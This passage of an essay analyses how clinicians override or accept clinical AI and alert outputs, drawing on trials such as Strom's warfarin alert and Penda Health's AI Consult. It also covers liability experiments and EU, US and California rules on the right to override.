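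Interactive segmentation applies the same idea to contours. The clinician clicks on a spot that the outline wrongly includes or leaves out, and the model redraws the outline, often on neighbouring slices too. If each click takes 2.5 seconds and checking the new outline takes ten, she could complete nine rounds in less time than the two-minute manual repair.

A new outline may also change parts the physician has already approved. The software should highlight the changes and let her undo them, as with instructed edits to text, and it could let her lock slices she is satisfied with. She also has to know where the line belongs. Where the edge of a bladder cancer target is invisible, a click would move the line faster than a brush, but she could still stop correcting too soon.

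## Overriding alerts and treatment recommendations

A drafted note or contour takes effect once the clinician approves it, whereas after an alert, her own plan takes effect unless she changes it. Suppose a doctor prescribes an antibiotic that interacts with her patient's blood thinner. By Kieras's figures, she can close the warning in about 2.5 seconds. Acting on it means choosing another drug, checking the dose and perhaps explaining the new plan to the patient, which might take two minutes.

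Closing the warning is an override, so with alerts the override is quick and acceptance is slow. The usual failure is therefore underreliance.

### Why clinicians stop reading alerts

The two-stage model needs only a small change to fit alerts. Let p be the chance that an alert deserves action, v the seconds it takes to read and consider it, and k the seconds it takes to act on it. As before, L is the value to the clinician of preventing the harm, in seconds of her time. Assume that she recognises an alert that deserves action once she reads it.

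If she closes every alert unread, her expected cost per alert is p × L. If she reads it, the cost is v + p × k. Reading is worthwhile when

L > k + v / p.

The table assumes that an alert takes 10 seconds to read and 120 to act on.

| Alerts that deserve action | Reading pays only if the harm is worth more than |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 170 seconds |
| 1 in 20 | 320 seconds |
| 1 in 100 | 1,120 seconds |

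More accurate alerts give the doctor more reason to read them, whereas a more accurate scribe gives her less reason to check its notes. A designer can also make alerts quicker to act on, for instance by offering a safe alternative drug that the doctor can order with one click. If that cuts k from 120 seconds to 30, every threshold in the table falls by 90 seconds, which is a big improvement when one alert in five is useful but hardly matters when one in 100 is.

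Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing alerts after seeing too many that didn't matter. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, warn that a large number of alerts can lead doctors to override important ones along with unimportant ones.

In the model, this could happen even to a conscientious doctor. If one alert in 20 deserves action, there is about a 21% chance that 30 alerts in a row will all be useless. She may reasonably conclude that the alerts are worthless and start closing them unread. Because she no longer reads them, she won't notice if the hospital removes the useless ones. A hospital that improves its alerts may therefore have to tell clinicians about the change, or show them examples, before they start reading alerts again.

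### How often clinicians override, and how often they should

In a randomised trial led by Brian Strom at two Philadelphia hospitals, control-group clinicians who ordered warfarin (a blood thinner) together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (an antibiotic) went ahead with the order within ten minutes in 128 of 148 cases (86%). They worked under the hospitals' usual system, in which a pharmacist telephoned about the combination, which raises the risk of bleeding. Strom considered it one of the very few drug interactions known to matter, according to Penn Medicine, the health system that ran the hospitals.

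Some patients need both of the drugs that the alert warns against combining, so a high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are careless. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year received both, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. Somebody has to review individual cases to find out how many overrides are mistakes.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, had an expert panel review 1,000 red alerts from AI Consult, a tool used in Kenya. AI Consult uses a language model to check clinicians' notes during the visit and shows a red alert if it finds a serious problem. The panel rated 918 of the alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate.

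| What the clinician did | Red alerts |
|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Followed part of it | 573 |
| Followed none of it | 232 |

The panel thought the clinician's decision was justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Even if all 284 were among the 805 in which the clinician didn't fully follow the advice, the other 521 (65%) would still be unjustified. The true share could be lower if clinicians had good reasons that they didn't write down, since the panel relied on records. But the figures fit the prediction that clinicians will often reject good advice when acting on it takes work.

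### A warning that was hard to dismiss

A soft stop is a warning that the clinician can dismiss, and a hard stop blocks the action altogether. Strom and his colleagues tested an intermediate design, which they called a "nearly hard stop". When a clinician in the intervention group ordered warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole together, a window appeared with a message that the system could not process the order. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes two ways to proceed. The clinician could enter that the antibiotic was to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mostly affects people with weak immune systems, or telephone the pharmacist.

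The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians and began in August 2006. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57%) | 20 (14%) |

This is a very large effect for a change to one window. But the ten-minute limit may exaggerate it, because a control clinician who changed the order after a later call from the pharmacist would still count as having gone ahead.

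The researchers ended the trial early, after about six months, because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. Penn Medicine says none of the four was harmed.

If clinicians in the intervention group had reordered the drug as often as the control group did, they would have done so in about 85 more cases. There was therefore roughly one serious delay for every 21 additional orders that the alert stopped. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many bleeds the alert prevented, which the reordering rate doesn't measure. The ethics board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the alert would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unfair.

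The alert probably made justified overrides too difficult. Only one diagnosis unlocked the order on the screen, and any other good reason required a telephone call. Designers who use a hard stop should list the common legitimate exceptions on the screen and provide a fast route for urgent cases. Someone should also check within hours what happened to each patient whose order the system blocked.

### Asking doctors to justify antibiotics

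Another way to make dismissing an alert take more effort is to ask for a written reason. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Antibiotics don't help with most colds, acute bronchitis or flu. The record system prompted some of the clinicians to write a justification when they prescribed an antibiotic for one of these diagnoses. The trial also tested a prompt that suggested other treatments and monthly emails that compared each clinician's prescribing with that of the best performers.

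The table shows how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics inappropriately. The first two columns come from MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, and the last comes from CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, which covers the year after the interventions stopped.

| | Before | After 18 months | Start and end of the following year |
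|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 24.1% | 13.1% | 14.2% → 11.8% |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% → 10.2% |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 4.8% → 6.3% |

Antibiotic prescribing fell by 18 percentage points among clinicians who had to justify it and by 11 points in the control group, so the justification prompt seems to account for about seven points. Suggesting other treatments made them easier to choose without making antibiotics harder to prescribe, and it did not significantly reduce prescribing beyond the decline in the control group.

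A year after the prompts stopped, the justification group no longer differed significantly from the control group. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have quickly noticed the prompts were gone. The effect of peer comparison lasted better, perhaps because it had made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves. The clinicians were volunteers, so a hospital that requires the prompt for everyone might see a weaker effect. A doctor could also avoid the prompt by recording a diagnosis that justifies an antibiotic, which would look like better prescribing in the data.

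### When the default is wrong

Asking clinicians to justify a choice pushes them towards the option that needs no justification. In Meeker and colleagues' trial, that option was not prescribing antibiotics for illnesses they don't treat, which is nearly always right. If software asks for a reason whenever clinicians reject an AI recommendation, it pushes them towards the AI's answer, which helps the patient only if the AI is right.

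Whether requiring a written reason for each override will help depends on how often the AI is right when the clinician disagrees with it. The AI's overall accuracy is a poor guide to this. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 950 are right. The clinician overrides 40 of the 50 wrong ones and, by mistake, 20 of the right ones, so the AI was right in only 20 of the 60 cases she overrode. If having to write a reason makes her drop 30% of both her correct and her mistaken overrides, the requirement prevents six mistakes and causes twelve.

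The same requirement to give reasons could improve other clinicians' decisions. When the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study disagreed with the AI, the AI was right in about 71% of cases. If being asked for reasons had made them drop some overrides at random, they would have gained more right answers than they lost.

The calculation may undervalue requiring a reason for each override, because the requirement could make clinicians drop their weakest overrides first. But the overrides that are hardest to explain aren't always the weakest. An experienced nurse may be right that a patient looks ill before she can say why. Until a hospital knows whether clinicians or the AI are usually right when they disagree, it should require reasons only where the default is very safe, such as not giving a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy.

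Alerts without a hard stop can also push people towards a harmful default. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. But surgical site infections rose after one hospital alert encouraged doctors to shorten preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. The alert may not have caused the rise, but prescribing that improves by an alert's standard can still leave patients worse off.

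### An extra click for simulated psychologists

*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) appears to provide strong evidence that making overrides harder increases acceptance of AI ratings. The paper describes a test system for AI that rates the severity of depression and post-traumatic stress. Accepting the AI's rating took one click, and in some conditions overriding it took an extra confirmation. Over 480,000 simulated decisions, the extra click raised acceptance by 22.9 percentage points.

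A program, not a psychologist, made all of these decisions. It gave each possible action a probability and picked one at random according to those probabilities. If it picked an override whose probability was below a threshold, it changed the override to an acceptance. The threshold represents the effort of the extra click.

Suppose the program has a 60% chance of accepting a rating, a 30% chance of lowering it and a 10% chance of raising it. With a threshold of 20%, every attempt to raise the rating becomes an acceptance, and acceptance climbs to 70%. With a threshold of 35%, both kinds of override become acceptances, and acceptance reaches 100%. The rule can only turn overrides into acceptances, so the extra click was bound to raise acceptance, by an amount that depends on the numbers the researchers chose. The 22.9-point increase therefore results from how the program works and is not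 evidence about how people behave.

The same problem affects the paper's claim that the extra click adds little time. The paper reports that 95% of decisions took less than about 139 milliseconds, which is half the time Kieras allows for pressing a single key. Cenacchi and colleagues also treat higher acceptance as an improvement, but that is true only if the AI's ratings are better than the psychologist's. The system could still be useful for finding broken buttons or missing log entries before a study with real clinicians.

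### Interrupting only for serious concerns

Penda Health, the clinic network in Nairobi that uses AI Consult, tried to get clinicians to act on advice without blocking them. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship and see patients on their own. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the tool sorts its concerns into three colours:

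- Green: a tick shows that the tool has found no problem.
- Yellow: a bell appears, and the clinician can open the advice or ignore it.
- Red: a window opens, and the clinician must view and acknowledge it before continuing.

A red alert is a soft stop, since the clinician can acknowledge it and keep her plan. Penda changed the design several times after watching how clinicians responded.

| Problem | Change |
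|---|---|
| Clinicians had to ask for feedback and did so in only about 60% of visits | The tool ran by itself in the background |
| Advice arrived as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, after the clinician had explained the plan | The tool ran whenever the clinician finished a field, such as the diagnosis |
| Acknowledging one red alert could set off another | Acknowledging an alert no longer started a new check |
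| Gaps in the patient's history caused too many red alerts | Penda relaxed the threshold for history |
| Clinicians waited in case an alert was coming | Penda added the green tick |
| Replies were slow when many clinicians used the tool at once | Engineers cut the average reply to under three seconds |

Several of these changes made the advice easier to act on. Changing a diagnosis before anyone else has heard it is quicker and less awkward than taking back a plan after the patient has left for the pharmacy. Penda also chose GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, partly for its speed, because better advice would have been less useful if it came too late.

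Penda tested the tool by giving access to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the others, the tool ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. The study covered almost 40,000 visits in early 2025. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate.

At first the "left in red" rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the visible alerts made little difference. It then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. By then Penda had made the alerts faster and more reliable, but it had also begun coaching clinicians and showing them how their rates ranked against their colleagues'. The study can't separate the effects of these changes. Meeker and colleagues' results suggest that the comparison with colleagues could have caused much of the drop.

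Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of the visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. In the first month, before the coaching, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been due to chance. A separate trial has since been done, which is helpful because OpenAI funded this study and several of its staff were authors.

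The colours were a rough guide to how serious a problem was. Raters found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the last treatment alert was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. The raters often disagreed with each other, so these rates are imprecise. But a clinician who took the green tick as proof that her treatment was right would often be mistaken. The tick would be safer if it indicated only that the tool had finished its check.

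Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it barely changed in the other group. Korom and colleagues think clinicians were learning from the alerts. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that avoided alerts, since their notes became longer.

Acting on the advice took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without, and the gap was widest when the tool ran many checks. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a clinical officer says her team may see five or six patients an hour. At six an hour, an extra 3.4 minutes per patient would reduce that to four or five. Good advice can also disappoint patients. In an unplanned analysis, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate drugs sought care elsewhere,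 compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones.

Among the clinicians with the highest "left in red" rates, the rate rose again towards the end of the study, and Korom and colleagues suggest that these clinicians may have been generally disengaged. In three of the seven safety reports from the group with the tool, its advice would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen or followed it. One concerned a baby with low oxygen levels who died early in the study, when red alerts didn't always appear on the screen, so the clinician may never have seen them. None of the reports found that the tool's advice had caused harm.

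### The later trial

Agweyu and colleagues followed this with a randomised trial of 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics, with no added incentives to use the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference could be due to chance. Michigan Public quotes one of the researchers as saying that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

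An expert panel judged that the notes written with the tool more often contained an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan, but better notes don't necessarily mean better care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied a similar tool in Nigeria in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*. Reviewers rated plans made with AI more favourably, but physicians at the clinics saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. Health workers also followed the AI's advice only slightly more often when it matched the physician's decision than when it didn't. If clinicians can't tell good advice from bad, an interface that persuades them to follow more of the AI's advice will lead them to follow more bad advice as well as more good advice.

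Penda's optional alerts may still be worth keeping. The officer who spoke to Michigan Public described a four-month-old boy who she thought had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She finds the advice helpful only about half the time, though it is rarely wrong. One case can't show how often yellow alerts matter, but it shows why a designer might want to keep some alerts below the red threshold.

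### Collecting reasons cheaply

Asking clinicians why they overrode an alert can reveal that the alert is faulty, but requiring a reason discourages overrides. A designer can avoid this by asking after the override has taken effect and letting the clinician ignore the question. By Kieras's figures, tapping a button takes about 2.5 seconds, while typing ten words takes about 17.

Penda's tool had a simple version of this, which let clinicians give any response a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They rated 12.5% of the 155,450 responses, or more than 19,000, and 1,069 of those ratings were negative. About 13% of ratings were negative in the first two weeks, while Penda was still revising the model's instructions, and between 4% and 7% in later weeks. Optional ratings can therefore show whether a tool is improving, though the negative share may also have fallen because clinicians who disliked the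 tool stopped rating it.

The comments in Penda's staff survey were more useful to designers than a thumbs down, which doesn't show what to fix. One clinician complained that a single immediate dose produced a red alert for incomplete treatment. Another got red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. An engineer could turn each complaint into a test case. Penda also learned from clinicians that the tool was recommending tests its clinics didn't have.

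These complaints suggest a few buttons that could appear after an override, such as "Wrong for this patient", "Already done", "Not available here" and "Patient declined". An optional text box would let clinicians report anything else, including faults the designer didn't anticipate.

Clinicians are likely to give less accurate reasons for an override when they must enter one to place the order. In the Philadelphia trial, a busy clinician could get past the alert by entering Pneumocystis prevention whether or not it was true. Clinicians who are asked afterwards don't need a false reason to get the order through, though they may still tap the nearest button to clear the question. The hospital can check a sample of reasons against patient records. If a doctor tapped "Already done" for a kidney test, for example, the result should be in the record. Hospitals can also use overrides to monitor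 quality, as long as they don't assume that every override means the AI was wrong.

### Accepting part of a recommendation

Buttons that offer only "accept" and "reject" don't suit treatment advice with several parts. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and Levin (2023) gave 24 intensive care clinicians AI treatment recommendations and asked them to make decisions about real cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Explanations generally increased the clinicians' confidence in the AI. Some clinicians ignored the advice and others trusted it, but clinicians often chose which parts to follow, reject or delay, which the researchers call "negotiation".

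Clinicians in Kenya seem to have done something similar, since they partly followed the advice in 57% of the red alerts that the panel reviewed. But partial acceptance isn't necessarily safe. Clinicians partly followed 573 alerts and the panel approved only 284 decisions in total, so it must have judged many of the partial acceptances unjustified. It is harder to say who was right in sepsis cases, because doctors treat sepsis in different ways and patients can do badly even after the best possible decision.

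The interface should at least make partial acceptance as easy as rejection. Suppose the AI recommends more fluid and a drug to raise blood pressure, but the doctor wants to give the fluid first and see how the patient responds. If she can only accept or reject the whole recommendation, she may reject it and enter the fluid order by hand, and the log will record a rejection even though she followed half the advice. With a separate button for each part, she could order the fluid in one click and postpone the drug. The software could then remind her about the drug in an hour and show her the new blood pressure readings.

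## Liability, records and legal duties

A doctor who rejects an AI recommendation may have to defend that decision months later, and a better interface can do little about that. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid lump by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she follows the AI, the patient may have a biopsy he doesn't need. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the AI then turns out to be right, the patient's treatment is delayed and she may be liable.

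Fear of blame can lead a doctor to accept output that she thinks is probably wrong. Suppose the endocrinologist believes there is a 60% chance that the AI is wrong. If both possible mistakes would harm the patient equally, she should override it. But if she expects twice as much blame for wrongly overriding the AI as for wrongly accepting its finding, her expected blame is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for overriding and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for accepting. She would have to be more than two-thirds sure that the AI was wrong before overriding it carried less expected blame.

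### Keeping or deleting the AI's result

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested whether radiologists defer more to an AI when its results will stay on file. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the researchers supplied simulated AI results, 12 of which were wrong. In two of these sessions, they told the radiologists that the AI results would be saved, and in the other, that they would be deleted. In the last session, the AI results also included a box around anything flagged as suspicious.

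One radiologist doubted the cover story and hadn't noticed the difference between saving and deleting, so the researchers analysed the other five. The table covers only the cases in which the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | Result saved | Result deleted | Result saved, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer missed (4 cases the AI called normal) | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Unneeded follow-up (8 cases the AI called abnormal) | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

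The wrong AI results caused most of the added errors whether or not the radiologists expected them to stay on file. Deleting them reduced unneeded follow-ups by 5.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the increase the AI had caused. That difference was statistically significant, but with five radiologists and eight cases it is only about two decisions out of 40. Deleting them also reduced missed cancers, but that reduction could be due to chance. The box reduced missed cancers by more, but practice may have helped because the session with the box always came last.

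The effect could be larger in a real hospital, because the radiologists in the experiment could not be sued. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't reproduce the real consequences of keeping a result on file. They assume that radiologists see agreeing with the AI as legally safer when its opinion is on record, but they didn't measure what the radiologists were thinking.

Some hospitals keep AI findings permanently on the stored images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. Mark Watts, an imaging executive, recalls deciding that a group of 19 hospitals would instead show radiologists the software's marks on mammograms but delete them from permanent storage. After deletion, the next radiologist can't see what the software flagged, and a patient whose cancer was missed may lose evidence of how it happened. The hospital also loses the data it would need to find out whether the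 radiologist or the software was right. It could keep the AI's output in a separate quality database instead of on the image, although a court might still order the hospital to hand it over.

Accepting the AI's advice also leaves a record. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), all ten physicians interviewed worried that relying on an AI without thinking critically could count as negligence. One was also unsure how documenting that they had accepted or rejected the advice would affect their liability.

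Some physicians in *It's still 100% on me* (2026) asked for hospital guidelines to appear beside the AI's recommendation, partly because following hospital policy offers some legal protection. A designer could let doctors attach the relevant guideline to a decision with one click, which would take much less effort than writing the justifications that discourage clinicians from overriding alerts. But this helps only when a guideline supports the decision. A doctor who overrides the AI because a patient is unusual still has to explain why.

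### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed

Several experiments have tested whether doctors are right to fear blame for disagreeing with an AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice.

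In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. They analysed responses from 1,202 US laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after receiving a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy. They then rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

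| Treatment given | AI's advice | US laypeople | German physicians | German laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Agreed with it | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Disagreed with it | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard | Agreed with it | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard | Disagreed with it | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for one of the German physicians' averages, but the scale ends at 7 and its other figures imply 6.07.)

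For the same treatment, every group rated the doctor lower when the AI had disagreed. US laypeople's ratings were about 0.4 points lower whether the treatment was standard or not. The largest drop, about 0.8 points, was among German physicians when the doctor chose non-standard treatment against the AI's advice. Their drop for standard treatment was small and could be due to chance, as could the German laypeople's drop for non-standard treatment.

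All the averages are above the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant did not think any of these doctors had behaved unreasonably. A doctor who gives standard treatment against an AI's advice therefore seems in a fairly strong position. The study has important limits. Participants judged a short written case alone, without hearing lawyers or discussing it with other jurors. The AI was also the hospital's routine system, and people might blame a doctor less for rejecting an unfamiliar one.

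Radiologists who overrule an AI's finding may face greater legal risk. In an experiment described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), laypeople read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Just over 56% sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, and half did when the AI had also missed the bleed. Participants judged the radiologist more harshly if the AI had found it. Penn State reports that participants who learned the AI's error rates were less inclined to hold the radiologist liable. A hospital that knows how often its AI raises false alarms can therefore help its radiologists explain why they rejected a finding.

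A later experiment with 282 people, posted as *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, varied whether the radiologist had read a scan once or twice. The AI flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault if he had read the scan once, compared with 53% if he had read it twice.

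If a radiologist reads 60 scans a day and a second reading takes two minutes, reading every scan twice adds two hours. Bernstein, who also worked on the juror experiments, describes this trade-off between time and legal risk in an interview with AJMC (2026). A quicker option would be to take a second look only before rejecting an AI's flag. If that happens three times a day, it adds six minutes. Jurors might give her less credit for this than for two full readings, but the extra time would go to scans on which she and the AI disagree.

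### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

Some critics of clinical AI worry that the clinician will become a "liability sink" who takes the blame for an AI system's errors. The clinician signs off on the output, even though the developer chose the training data and the hospital chose the product. She may have had little time to check the output and no way to see how the system produced it. On this view, clinician oversight protects the developer and the hospital from lawsuits more reliably than it protects patients from errors.

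Clinicians expect to carry much of the blame. One clinician in the 2025 interview study said, "I'm the prescribing physician, it's still 100% on me". *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

An experiment outside medicine gives the argument some support. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), 199 people divided the blame for an accident among the victim, the organisation that deployed an AI, its user and the AI itself. About a third gave the AI some of the blame. When told that an AI can't legally be at fault, participants often moved its share to the victim and the user. In a hospital, the victim and the user would usually be the patient and the clinician.

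The law may not always hold clinicians liable for an AI's errors. Vignette studies suggest that a clinician gains some protection from liability by following the AI's advice when it matches standard care. But this protection rewards agreeing with the AI, so it may also make her less likely to catch its errors.

A stronger reply is that clinicians need some responsibility to give them a reason to check. In the two-stage model, L, the value a clinician places on stopping an error, includes her fear of liability. Suppose a doctor values stopping an error at 1,500 seconds of her time, and 600 of those seconds reflect her fear of a lawsuit. If the threshold for checking is 1,020 seconds, she checks. If the law removed her liability entirely, L would fall to 900 seconds and she would stop checking. The best arrangement probably leaves her responsible for errors she had a fair chance to catch, and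 makes developers and hospitals responsible for the rest. Courts would then have to decide what counts as a fair chance, which depends partly on how much time she had.

### When the time saved goes into more appointments

Employers can take away the time clinicians need to check AI output, even when the software makes checking easy. HealthDay describes a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente, Paul Boyer, who spends time correcting his AI scribe's notes. He can mostly ignore the tool for now, but he worries that managers will schedule more patients because they expect it to save time. Kaiser says it doesn't require clinicians to use AI.

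The same article cites a study of five hospitals in which the heaviest users of scribes saved more than half an hour a day. Suppose a doctor saves 30 minutes a day partly because she signs notes after a glance. Checking 20 notes properly, at 40 seconds each, would take about 13 minutes. If her clinic adds one 20-minute appointment, only ten of the 30 minutes remain, so proper checking would make her day longer than it was before she had the scribe.

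Radiologists face similar pressure. In a survey of 35 radiologists in southern France, reported in *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*, 80% read more than 20 CT scans in a four-hour shift, which leaves less than 12 minutes for each. The article cites an estimate that doubling the reading rate raises the risk of missed findings by 25%. If a hospital wants clinicians to check AI output, it should subtract the checking time from the expected time savings before setting their schedules.

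### What European and US rules ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system.

Article 14 therefore requires more than an override button, since a control that nobody has time to use would hardly allow effective oversight. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But neither provision limits how long an override may take or how many outputs one person may review. A manufacturer could probably satisfy the awareness requirement with a warning about automation bias, although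 the experiments on clinicians give little reason to think a warning would prevent it.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission's original proposal set the later date for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may not count as high-risk.

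Under US law, some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions, including that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images can't use this exemption. The review condition doesn't require an override control, and a developer can choose not to meet it and seek clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead.

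In its 2022 guidance, the FDA warned that automation bias is more likely when a clinician has to act urgently, because she has too little time to consider other information. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. The revision couldn't remove the independent-review condition, because Congress wrote it into the statute. But the FDA can change its view of urgent decisions without a new law, so a company that makes software for emergencies should work from the 2026 text.

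The US rules closest to a usability requirement are those for certifying electronic health records, and the government has proposed weakening them. HealthDay reports that the proposal would drop requirements for "user-centered design", in which developers test products on doctors and nurses. It would also end "model cards", which let clinicians look up how a developer built and tested an AI tool. Public comments closed in February 2026, and the proposal was still going through the regulatory process in May.

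The scribe company Abridge broadly supports the changes, and a consultant quoted in the article says the old rules overburdened record systems. Officials also say few clinicians used the model cards, which is plausible, since a description of the training data is little help to a busy doctor who doubts a dose. The American Hospital Association still wants to keep the cards, presumably because hospitals can use the information when choosing a product.

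Dropping the usability tests seems likely to do more harm to overrides. Raj Ratwani, a researcher who studies how people use medical technology, gives the example of a doctor ordering Tylenol who has to choose among 30 versions. Testing on real users is a good way to find such problems, although the rule covers record systems in general and doesn't specifically require tests of how easily clinicians can correct AI output. An executive at one health-records company thinks the proposal would still require the tests but would no longer require companies to report the results. If she is right, hospitals would have less evidence for comparing products.

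### Proposals for a right to override

Some clinicians can't override software even when they notice an error. According to MeriTalk, US Senator Ed Markey has described nurses who need permission to override a recommendation. His *Right to Override Act* (2025), introduced with Senator Richard Blumenthal, would require employers to let health professionals override an output "in a timely manner" when they judge it right for the patient. Employers would have to train staff in when and how to override, and couldn't punish anyone for a proper override, for example with a bad review or a more burdensome schedule.

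The bill goes further than most rules towards making overrides usable, though it doesn't guarantee clinicians time to check the AI's output. It also restricts the sharing of data that show how often an identifiable clinician follows or rejects the AI's advice. But it makes an exception for malpractice cases, so a clinician who fears a lawsuit would have as much reason as before to worry about the record. The Senate has referred the bill to a committee.

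California has gone further with legislation, but it settled for a fairly weak duty. The version of AB 1979 that the Medical Board of California analysed in May 2026 required health facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a decision-support system's output, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgement when approving such a decision. The version in the Board's August *Legislative Analysis* (2026) required them only to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise that judgement, so a hospital could arguably comply even if its doctors signed everything unread.

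California's governor signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), the law doesn't apply to automated documentation that involves no professional judgement, so it may do little for a doctor correcting an AI scribe's note. Regulators or courts will have to decide whether "reasonable steps" include enough time to check an AI recommendation.

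On the same day, the governor vetoed AB 2575, which would have more directly protected clinicians who override AI. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), the bill would have banned retaliation against workers for relying on a decision-support system or declining to. It would also have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing in their defence that the clinician's failure to override the output was a "superseding cause" of the harm, meaning a later event that relieves the developer or hospital of liability.

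The second provision directly addressed the liability-sink argument. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) notes that state law already prevents a defendant from claiming that an AI caused the harm autonomously. After the veto, a company still can't put all the blame on the software, but it can try to blame the clinician who failed to override the software. National Nurses United (2026) supported the bill because it would have made it harder to scapegoat health workers.

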